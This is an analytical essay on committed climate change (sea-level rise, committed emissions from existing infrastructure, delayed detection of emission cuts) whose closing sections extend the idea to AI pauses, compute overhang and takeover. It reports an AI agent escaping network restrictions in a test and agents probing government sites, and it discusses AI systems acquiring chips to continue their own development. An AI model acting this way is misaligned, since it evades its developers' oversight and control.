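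Each five-year delay in the peak adds 15 to 20 cm to the median rise by 2300. At the 95th percentile, which only one outcome in twenty exceeds, the same delay adds 0.8 to 1 m if people stop at net zero CO2, and 0.4 to 0.7 m if they go on to net zero for all greenhouse gases. The widely quoted figure of up to a metre applies only to net zero CO2.

Total emissions reached a record in 2026, so the scenarios that peak in 2020 or 2025 are no longer possible. The scenarios that peak in 2030 or 2035 still assume very fast cuts after the peak. Their median sea-level rise is 1.45 to 1.64 m with net zero CO2 and 1.05 to 1.23 m with net zero greenhouse gases.

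Mengel and colleagues' totals for strong emissions cuts are much higher than the newer ones. They used different emissions paths, and the Antarctic part of their model responded strongly to warming, following evidence that was new at the time. The newer version of the sea-level model in MAGICC gives less rise at low emissions than the previous version. A change of this size within seven years, in work by some of the same researchers, is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single total for 2300.

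### Whether 1.5°C is safe for the ice sheets

Stokes and colleagues argue that 1.5°C of warming is too much for the polar ice sheets, and that even 1.2°C, if it lasted, would probably raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries. They suggest that a safe limit is near 1°C or lower, but call this a hypothesis because few researchers have modelled ice sheets in a climate cooler than today's.

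Some of the evidence for long-term sea-level rise comes from the last interglacial, a warm period about 125,000 years ago. The world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and the sea was probably several metres higher than it is now. The exact height has become less certain, because Levermann and colleagues used 5 to 9 m in 2013, while two later studies from the Bahamas give only 1 to 4 m.

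The comparison with today is also imperfect. Changes in Earth's orbit caused that warmth by strengthening summer sunlight in the far north, and Arctic records show local warming of 4 to 8°C. Greenland may therefore have melted more than it would today at the same global average temperature. Other differences could make future sea-level rise larger than the past suggests. Greenland and Antarctica may have lost ice at different times then, which would have kept peak sea level lower, whereas both are shrinking now. Warming from CO2 could also last longer than the orbital warming did.

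Ice-sheet models give more direct evidence. In one study that Stokes and colleagues review, holding the climate at its 2020 state causes Antarctica to add 1.34 m to sea level by 2500, but that simulation includes ice-cliff collapse, a disputed process. In another, present-day conditions lead to about 1 m of rise by 3000. A third finds that the grounding lines in the Amundsen Sea are not yet retreating irreversibly, but that they eventually would if today's climate lasted, adding 2.7 to 3.5 m over thousands of years.

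These results are good evidence that staying at 1.5°C of warming would be unsafe. They do not show that past emissions have already made several metres of sea-level rise unavoidable, because the models hold the climate at its present state. The temperature might fall if people stopped all greenhouse gas emissions, and it would fall further if they also removed CO2. Some West Antarctic glaciers may keep shrinking even then. In one simulation, parts of the ice sheet continued to shrink after the modellers turned off all melting by the ocean.

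### Rate and total

The total rise determines which land people can eventually keep. About 230 million people live on land less than 1 m above sea level, and around a billion on land less than 10 m above it. The rate determines how long they have to build defences or move. A sea wall with 1 m of spare height would last about 220 years at today's 4.5 mm a year, 100 years at 10 mm a year and 50 years at 20 mm a year.

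According to the IPCC, sea-level rise of 10 to 20 mm a year would make it hard to carry out measures that take a long time to plan. If the recent acceleration continued, the sea could be rising by more than 10 mm a year by 2100. About 14,700 years ago, it rose by 3.5 to 4 m in a century, or 35 to 40 mm a year, though there was much more ice to melt then.

For a port or flood barrier due for replacement in 50 years, the rate of sea-level rise over the next few decades matters most, and sea level in 2300 hardly affects the design. The total long-term rise matters more in deciding where to build a new city district or whether to relocate a town, because those choices can last for centuries. A low-lying island can eventually lose its land even if the sea rises slowly.

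Slowing sea-level rise is valuable even if nobody can stop it, because it gives coastal communities more time to adjust to the same eventual rise. If 3 m of rise takes 1,000 years, they can replace their buildings and defences many times during that period.

### Cooling and CO2 removal

In the simple equation above, the rise stops when 2.3 × T equals S. Stopping it today would require cooling to about 0.1°C above pre-industrial levels. If warming stayed at 1.5°C until 2300, the sea would have risen by about 1.35 m in total, and cooling to 0.6°C would be enough to stop it. The required temperature is higher in that case only because more of the rise would already have happened.

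Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries*. They calculated how long people would have to remove more CO2 than they emit to stop both sea-level rise and the loss of carbon from permafrost. In their most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7°C, net removal reaches roughly 18 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and warming falls to slightly below 0.5°C before both stop. In their most pessimistic scenario, warming peaks at about 2.5°C, net removal is only about 9 billion tonnes a year, and both stop when warming is slightly below 1.5°C, after much more sea-level rise.

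Removal has to continue well beyond the twenty-third century in all four scenarios. The date when it can end varies by at least two centuries within each scenario, because the technology and the response of ice and permafrost are not well known. Two intermediate scenarios, one with slower emission cuts and one with less removal, end at similar temperatures and sea levels, so neither cuts nor removal can easily make up for a failure of the other.

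Even the smaller amount of removal is about 4,500 times what methods other than planting trees removed in 2025. Cooling from 1.7 to 0.5°C would require removing about 2,700 billion tonnes of CO2, by the usual rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. That is more than 60 years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

Cooling would slow some parts of the rise sooner than others. In Mengel and colleagues' scenarios with falling temperatures, the contributions from thermal expansion, glaciers and Antarctica can level off, while Greenland's continues. In the Amundsen Sea, warm ocean water would have to melt the ice more slowly than it does today for the grounding lines to advance again within two centuries, and snowfall would have to increase substantially to reverse the loss. Surface cooling would not quickly change the deep water that reaches the ice.

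Lowering sea level is far harder than slowing its rise. Ice sheets can retreat in centuries or millennia but take tens of thousands of years to regrow. In one model, the West Antarctic ice sheet returned to its present size only when global temperature fell to 1°C below its pre-industrial level.

Bednar and colleagues also argue that states may come to have a legal duty to remove CO2 for centuries. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must do what they can to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and the paper argues that continuing sea-level rise is such a harm. The court addressed harm so far in the future only indirectly, so this is a possible reading of its opinion, not an established obligation. Bednar and colleagues do not argue for lowering the sea again, because once people have moved or built defences for a given level, further removal benefits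 them less and less.

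## Emissions built into existing infrastructure

The zero emissions commitment for CO2 is close to zero, but nobody can stop emissions overnight. Existing power stations, steelworks, lorries and boilers will keep emitting CO2 until somebody closes, replaces or converts them. Matthews and Weaver attributed future warming to the inertia of societies and economies, and this equipment is a large part of that inertia. Committed emissions are the future emissions expected if existing equipment runs for its normal life, and they are the easiest part of the inertia to count.

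### One coal plant

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

committed emissions = capacity × use × emission rate × remaining lifetime

Davis and Socolow (2014), in *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions*, give averages for coal plants built between 2000 and 2012. These plants emit 1,090 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity and generate 44% of what they would at full power all year. For a new plant with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 1 gigawatt (GW), that runs for 40 years:

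1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.44 = 3.85 million MWh a year

3.85 million MWh × 1.09 tonnes = 4.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year

4.2 million tonnes × 40 years = 168 million tonnes of CO2

About 770 such plants would use up the 130 billion tonnes of CO2 that remained for 1.5°C at the start of 2026. The result changes a great deal with the plant's age and how its owner runs it:

| 1 GW coal plant | CO2 still to come |
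|---|---|
| New, runs for 40 years | 168 million tonnes |
| New, runs for 60 years | 252 million tonnes |
| New, closes after 25 years | 105 million tonnes |
| New, runs for 40 years at half the usual output | 84 million tonnes |
| 11 years old, closes at 40 | 122 million tonnes |

Governments normally count emissions in the year they occur. Davis and Socolow propose also recording a plant's lifetime emissions in the year it opens. The world's fossil-fuel power plants emitted 14 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2012, but the plants that opened that year would emit 19 billion over their lives. The emissions still expected from existing power plants had risen every year since 1950.

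The least certain input is the assumed lifetime of a plant. Among generators that had already closed, the median age at closure was 32 years for coal, 35 for oil and 37 for gas. These figures are probably too low for the whole fleet, because they leave out old generators that are still running. Davis and Socolow therefore use 40 years for every plant. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, a study of national coal pledges, gives a similar global average of 42 years for coal plants that have closed since 2001. For the world's power plants in 2012, committed CO2 is 98 billion tonnes if plants last 20 years, 307 billion if they last 40 and 578 billion if they last 60.

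### Adding up the world

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews made the first global estimate in 2010, in *Future CO2 emissions and climate change from existing energy infrastructure*. They found that existing equipment would emit roughly 500 billion tonnes of CO2, including 224 billion from power plants. Davis and Socolow's later figure for power plants, 307 billion tonnes, is higher partly because they assumed slightly longer lives. Judging by how their totals vary with lifetime, the longer lives account for about 25 billion tonnes of the increase, and newly built plants and different data account for the rest.

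*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates the future emissions of equipment that existed at the end of 2018. The researchers had data on individual power plants worldwide and on cement kilns and blast furnaces in China. For homes and businesses, they had to assume that equipment was about as old as the power plants in the same region. They estimated a total of 658 billion tonnes of CO2, including 358 billion from electricity, 162 billion from industry and 64 billion from transport. Industry and road transport emitted about the same amount in 2018, but industry has more emissions ahead because vehicles last only about a third as long as factories.

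China accounted for 270 billion tonnes, or 41%, largely because its equipment is young. In 2018 its coal plants were 11 years old on average, while those in the United States were almost 40. Power plants that companies had proposed but not yet finished would add 188 billion tonnes. Tong and colleagues report that the coal plants among them, with a total capacity of 579 GW, would emit 97 billion tonnes, or about 168 million tonnes per GW.

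In the same year, Smith and colleagues concluded that existing infrastructure did not yet commit the world to 1.5°C, which seems to contradict the title of Tong and colleagues' paper. Yet Smith and colleagues' estimate of committed emissions is larger, at about 715 billion tonnes. Both teams assumed that power plants last 40 years, so the disagreement is mostly about how much warming the emissions would cause. Tong and colleagues compared their total with an IPCC carbon budget of 420 to 580 billion tonnes, which allows for considerable future warming from methane and other non-CO2 emissions. Smith and colleagues assumed that people would phase out most of those emissions too, and their climate model produces less warming per tonne of CO2 than the IPCC assumed in its budget.

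Smith and colleagues put warming in 2018 at 1.1°C, which left 0.4°C before the 1.5°C limit. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 715 billion tonnes of CO2 would cause 0.32°C of warming, which is within the limit if nothing else adds to it. Allowing 0.1°C for other emissions would raise the total to 0.42°C, slightly over the limit.

In Smith and colleagues' simulations, warming stayed below 1.5°C in 64% of runs. The share rose above 67% when infrastructure lifetimes were ten years shorter, and was still more than half when they were ten years longer. Lifetimes mattered less than their effect on emissions might suggest, because uncertainty about the climate's response was so large.

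These results depended on replacing all worn-out equipment with clean alternatives from the end of 2018, which did not happen. Smith and colleagues also tested a start in 2030, which is now the more relevant case. More than half of those runs exceeded 1.5°C even with the shorter lifetimes, but more than two-thirds stayed below 2°C.

### Setting the total against today's budget

Tong and colleagues' figure is now eight years old, and some of those emissions have already happened. They fitted a curve for how emissions would fall if nobody built anything new, starting at 32.7 billion tonnes a year and declining slowly at first. By that curve, the equipment of 2018 emitted about 215 billion tonnes from 2019 to 2025, which leaves:

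658 − 215 = about 440 billion tonnes of CO2

That is more than three times IGCC's remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, and almost three times the Global Carbon Project's 150 billion. It would cause about 0.2°C of warming and take the world to roughly 1.64°C, after the usual allowance for non-CO2 emissions.

This rough update is probably too low because it leaves out everything built since 2018. According to *Large emission mitigation potential from sequencing fossil fuel extraction infrastructure retirement*, China's coal use grew by 4.5% a year and its gas use by 6.5% a year between 2019 and 2024. The estimate also leaves out emissions from deforestation and fuel extraction.

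Committed emissions can also be estimated from the fuel in mines and wells. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, a study of a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, cites an estimate that burning the oil, gas and coal reserves already under development would release 936 billion tonnes of CO2. This figure should not be added to the one for power plants and factories, because they burn the same fuel, but the overlap is only partial, since some of the fuel would go to equipment not yet built.

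The comparison with the zero emissions commitment supports Matthews and Weaver, but less strongly than the central figures suggest. Existing infrastructure adds about 0.2°C, while past CO2 emissions cause almost no further warming in the average model. But the warmest ZECMIP model warms by 0.29°C in the 50 years after emissions stop, so the climate's own inertia could add just as much. Stronger support comes from Tong and colleagues' conclusion that how far warming exceeds the Paris targets depends largely on what people build from now on.

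### How committed the emissions are

Davis and Socolow write that "'Committed' does not mean inevitable." A government can order a coal plant to close, but no one can make the ocean take up heat faster. Owners decide whether to close an old plant by comparing the income from running it with its running costs and the cost of a replacement. They seldom close one because it has worn out.

The owner of a coal plant cannot recover the cost of building it by closing it, so to replace it, a new wind farm may have to be cheaper than the coal plant's fuel and upkeep alone. This favours keeping the plant open. Of the coal generators that had closed by 2012, only 6% had run for less than 20 years.

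The equipment responsible for most committed emissions is cheap relative to the CO2 it will emit. Tong and colleagues valued power and industrial equipment at roughly $5 trillion after depreciation, with 519 billion tonnes of emissions still to come, or about $10 per tonne. Transport equipment is worth about two-thirds of the $22 trillion total but accounts for less than a tenth of the emissions. Closing coal plants early therefore makes more sense than scrapping cars early, provided clean electricity is available and affordable.

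The $10 is much less than the full cost of closing a plant because it leaves out replacement electricity, the owner's lost profits, and the jobs and tax revenue that a coal town loses. These losses fall on people who can organise against closure, while the benefits are spread across the world. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* finds that closing plants quickly requires governments to compensate those who lose out, which would be expensive in the largest coal-burning countries.

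Owners can reduce a plant's emissions without closing it early. Tong and colleagues found that reducing the utilization rate of power and industrial equipment by nine percentage points avoids about as much CO2 as shortening its life by five years, roughly 70 to 100 billion tonnes worldwide. A coal plant can therefore stay open as a backup for days with little wind or sun and emit far less than expected. Owners can also fit equipment to capture the CO2, though this is costly.

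Emissions cuts from using fossil-fuel equipment less are easier to reverse than cuts from retiring or replacing it. The Global Carbon Project expects oil emissions to fall by 1.9% in 2026, probably as a short-term response to the Iran conflict. The cars and ships that burned less oil still exist, so their emissions could rise again when supplies recover.

Emissions from proposed plants are much less locked in than those from existing ones. Two studies using data from 2016 estimated that proposed coal plants would emit 150 and 210 billion tonnes, respectively. Two years later, after many cancellations, Tong and colleagues put the figure at about 100 billion. The estimates leave out things that can be harder to change than a power plant, such as the layout of a suburb where people need to drive everywhere. Nobody has a good way to count the emissions that such a layout locks in, partly because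 electric cars could remove most of them without changing the layout.

### Why a successful cut can look like a failure

Emissions cuts take years to have a visible effect on global temperature. If total emissions fell by 5% a year from today's level, they would be 40% lower after ten years. By the usual rule of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the world would then be only about 0.05°C cooler than if emissions had stayed constant. The difference would take about 24 years to reach 0.2°C. El Niño and other natural swings can change the temperature by that much from one year to the next.

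In *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation* (2020), Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund calculated when such differences would become statistically detectable. They used a simple climate model to compare a moderate emissions scenario with versions in which people cut one pollutant starting in 2020. They then added natural variability from 32 runs of a full climate model and looked for the first year in which most pairs of results, with and without the cut, clearly differed.

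| Pollutant | Detectable if emissions stop in 2020 | Detectable if emissions fall 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Methane | 2039 | 2055 |
| Black carbon | 2028 | 2048 |
| Sulphur | 2026 (warming) | 2050 (warming) |

How soon an emissions cut shows up in temperatures does not indicate how much warming it will eventually avoid. Ending black carbon emissions would avoid only 0.09°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.05°C for CO2. Closing a coal plant cuts CO2 but also sulphur pollution, which has a cooling effect, so temperatures could at first barely change or even rise slightly.

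The temperature record could be misleading about whether emission cuts are working. In earlier work by the climate scientist Jochem Marotzke, more than a third of 100 simulations with very strong emission cuts showed faster warming over 2021–2035 than over 2006–2020, even though the cuts were working in every one of them.

In *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation*, Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022) objected that part of the delay in detection comes from the statistical test, which compares two temperature records without using any knowledge of what caused their ups and downs. Even a constant difference of 0.15°C would take about ten years of data to detect this way. Scientists can instead estimate the human-caused part of the observed warming and look for a change in it.

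This criticism is fair, and it means that people could know a cut was working before the dates in the table. But estimates of human-caused warming are uncertain too. Forster and colleagues put the current rate at 0.2 to 0.4°C per decade. Ten years of 5% cuts would lower the rate by roughly 0.08°C per decade, which would be hard to detect within that range. Some of the uncertainty would affect the rates before and after the cuts equally, so the change may be easier to detect than the range suggests.

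Removing known natural swings from the temperature record also makes the effect of emission cuts easier to detect. In *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*, Samset, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used a climate model to estimate how each month's pattern of sea temperatures affects the global average temperature, and subtracted that effect. The observed warming rate for 2001–2010 rose from 0.08 to 0.21°C per decade and the rate for 2011–2020 fell from 0.35 to 0.24°C, making the two nearly equal. In simulations, the same method made the effect of emission cuts detectable up to nine years earlier.

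For the first decade or so of a climate policy, emissions data and records of plant closures are better evidence of whether it is working than global temperature is. If a government closes a 1 GW coal plant 15 years early and replaces it with clean power, it avoids about 63 million tonnes of CO2. This reduces warming by about 0.00003°C, which is too small to detect.

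## What the distinction implies for AI development

Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on what people do next, because existing systems could cause some of the harm, but the rest would require companies to keep building more capable ones. Extending the idea of committed change to AI is an argument by analogy, and published comparisons of AI risk with climate change mostly draw other lessons. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has long worked on climate change, warns against treating one threshold as a cliff edge, as many people came to treat 1.5°C. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* observes that many harms come through a single channel, which is greenhouse gases for climate change and capability for AI.

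Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* finds that both debates centre on a point of no return. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines that point for AI as the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. That day could come years before any AI takes control. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who mentions climate change as a case where delayed effects can put people past the point of no return before the damage arrives.

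In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman system is still under control, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and rivals will soon release their own systems. Kokotajlo considers this situation already lost. But the harm depends on the rivals finishing their systems, so it is unavoidable only if nobody can stop or persuade them. The harm is therefore more like the committed emissions of a coal plant than the slow warming of the ocean.

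### Forecasts that assume continued growth

Many forecasts of catastrophe assume that companies will keep using more computing power to train AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 calculations, and a fictional company builds data centres that can train a model with 10^28, 500 times as many. Semafor describes the scenario as a prediction that humanity will not survive if progress continues unchecked.

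The same forecasters, led by Kokotajlo, later published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay comes entirely from decisions that nobody has yet made.

Changing one input can also move a forecast by years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calculates that current trends would produce a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030. If each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the time needed to build a cluster, the date moves to about 2035.

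These forecasts loosely resemble the constant-concentration commitment because both include future inputs that a reader can easily overlook. But holding CO2 steady requires a deep cut in emissions, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that effective training compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, is growing more than tenfold a year. A forecast that extends this growth is closer to a scenario of rising emissions, which few people would call committed.

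### What a halt to training would stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause by two rival countries, separates the danger of existing systems from the danger of building new ones:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. F is the capability of the best models, and v is how fast it rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having models of that capability in use, and k(F) × v is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge.

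If training stops, v is zero and the second danger disappears at once. The first falls only as safety research increases S. With Gan's numbers, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at any given capability and speed by about 64%.

Gan's main scenario begins when the leading country has AI that can automate the engineering of new AI. If both countries keep racing, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for three years, the probability over those years is 2.3%. Nearly all the danger in this scenario therefore comes from further development.

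That result follows largely from the model's assumptions. Gan takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed lies in the upper half of the capability range. The 2.3% figure leaves out whatever happens after the pause.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest models, a small real example of a halt. ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers kept running. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, an AI agent had got round network restrictions during a test and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

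The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It shows that a company can stop training quickly and still serve its customers, but a temporary stop by one company is weak evidence that all leading developers could stop for years. Their small number should make a wider halt easier to arrange than an end to CO2 emissions, which come from billions of people.

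### What would remain

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes models whose developers release the weights, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, from those available only through the developer's service. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its servers, but it cannot recall released weights from every computer that holds a copy, and the copies do not decay. Any danger from released models would therefore remain after a halt to training, and it could change as people found new ways to misuse the models or defend against them.

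Known algorithms also remain available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing a given sum buys grows about 1.3 times. With algorithmic progress alone, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Past work determines what it costs to copy a given capability today, but lowering that cost further requires more research and better chips. A ban that covers only the largest training runs would let both the research and the chip improvements continue.

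Until chips wear out, their owners can use them to train models or to run existing ones, while a coal plant's owner has fewer alternatives. A company with a long-term computing contract may have to pay whether or not it uses the chips, which gives it a reason to use them. It could do so by serving customers with existing models, so the contract doesn't commit it to training new ones.

People would also keep relying on AI systems already in use. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in as a past choice that effectively rules out alternatives, and finds that expensive, long-lived AI equipment creates inertia. Organisations that have rebuilt their routines around AI may find it hard to go back even if nobody trains another model. Like the emissions from existing power plants, this dependence can last a long time, but people can end it if they accept the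 expense and disruption.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

A pause might also make later progress faster. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes an overhang as the amount by which leading companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. If chips and algorithms improve during a pause, companies could train much stronger models as soon as it ends. Such a jump would resemble the termination shock that could follow a sudden end to solar geoengineering.

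The size of the overhang depends on what keeps growing. These are the increases in effective compute after a three-year pause:

| What continues during the pause | Increase after three years |
|---|---|
| Chips become cheaper, with a constant budget | 2.2 times |
| Chips become cheaper and algorithms improve | About 59 times |
| Total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes | 64 times |
| Total compute grows as in the early years of *AI 2040* | About 100 times |

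The last two rows leave out better algorithms, which would add to the increase.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. Progress might then resume at roughly its old rate instead of leaping ahead. A comment under it replies that three new generations of chips, each four times as good, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing after three years. The measured trend in prices implies only 2.2 times as much, so a very large overhang would require better algorithms or continued heavy spending.

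*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found none. Later discussion turned up one possible exception, the US navy between the world wars, though most other great powers' navies showed no such pattern. A comment on the AI Impacts blog argues that AI may differ because most other technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which will get cheaper even if AI development pauses.

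A pause in training would probably not end investment in chips, because companies could still earn money from existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary pause in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. It warns that companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

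Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the overhang argument to *AI 2040*, where software progress pauses while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway period of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. At that rate, a runaway period that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

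To address this, *AI 2040* proposes that each country put its data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement failed. Forethought doubts that governments would do so, since both sides would lose their data centres and much of their economies. It leans towards pausing the growth of hardware instead and letting software advance slowly. Governments could later add chips if that proved safer, but would struggle to get rid of chips they already had. The drawbacks are that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that gaining capability through more compute is probably safer than through new kinds of software.

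Growing compute can also weaken an agreement before it ends. In Gan's model, the trailing country would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have more compute to cover the same gap. The leader would have less time to respond, so preventing cheating would require more inspection. After about 19 months in the main example, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of inspection delays this point to about 32 months.

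A faster restart does not always mean more danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the effect of a one-year pause in which safety research achieves nothing. Danger adds up over time as a quantity H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.386, which gives 75%. A pause at the start adds 0.028 while the company waits, but saves 0.201 afterwards because the company spends less time at each dangerous level:

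1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213

The probability falls to about 70%. If the pause begins after about month 13 of the 18-month period, it raises the risk instead, because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model.

This calculation assumes that training twice as fast doubles the danger per month. People who worry about an overhang expect the danger to more than double, because researchers would have less time to notice and fix problems. Gan acknowledges that in that case, catching up quickly could add risk. Useful safety research would also change the result. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) under many assumptions favours moving quickly and then pausing briefly before deployment, which makes sense only if people can use the pause well.

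The case for an overhang is strongest if a pause stops large training runs but leaves chipmaking and research alone, and much weaker if the pause limits those too. The possibility of a jump is therefore a reason to design a pause carefully, but it does not show that the jump is committed, because companies would still have to resume training to cause it.

### Where the analogy fails

The near-zero warming after CO2 emissions stop depends on oceans and forests that remove CO2 on their own. No known process reduces the danger from AI in the same way. Safety knowledge lowers the danger in Gan's equation, but it grows only while people work on it. Stopping all AI research, including safety research, would therefore remove much of what could reduce the remaining danger.

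There is no agreed equation linking compute to harm from AI. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes and check it against observations, but Gan notes that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the hazard. Researchers therefore cannot calculate an AI equivalent of the zero-emissions commitment with any confidence, and they have no grounds for assuming it is close to zero.

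AI systems may also influence their own inputs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that they already help develop their successors. Thawing permafrost is partly similar, because warming releases carbon that causes more warming, but permafrost cannot pursue goals or work around obstacles. If an AI system could obtain chips and continue its own development, people might no longer be able to stop the inputs.

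The AI Futures Project finds it hard to say exactly when a takeover would become irreversible. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An earlier marker would be the point when a chief executive could no longer turn off the company's data centre. After that, the world could be committed to the harm even though causing it still required electricity and chips, because nobody could cut off the supply.
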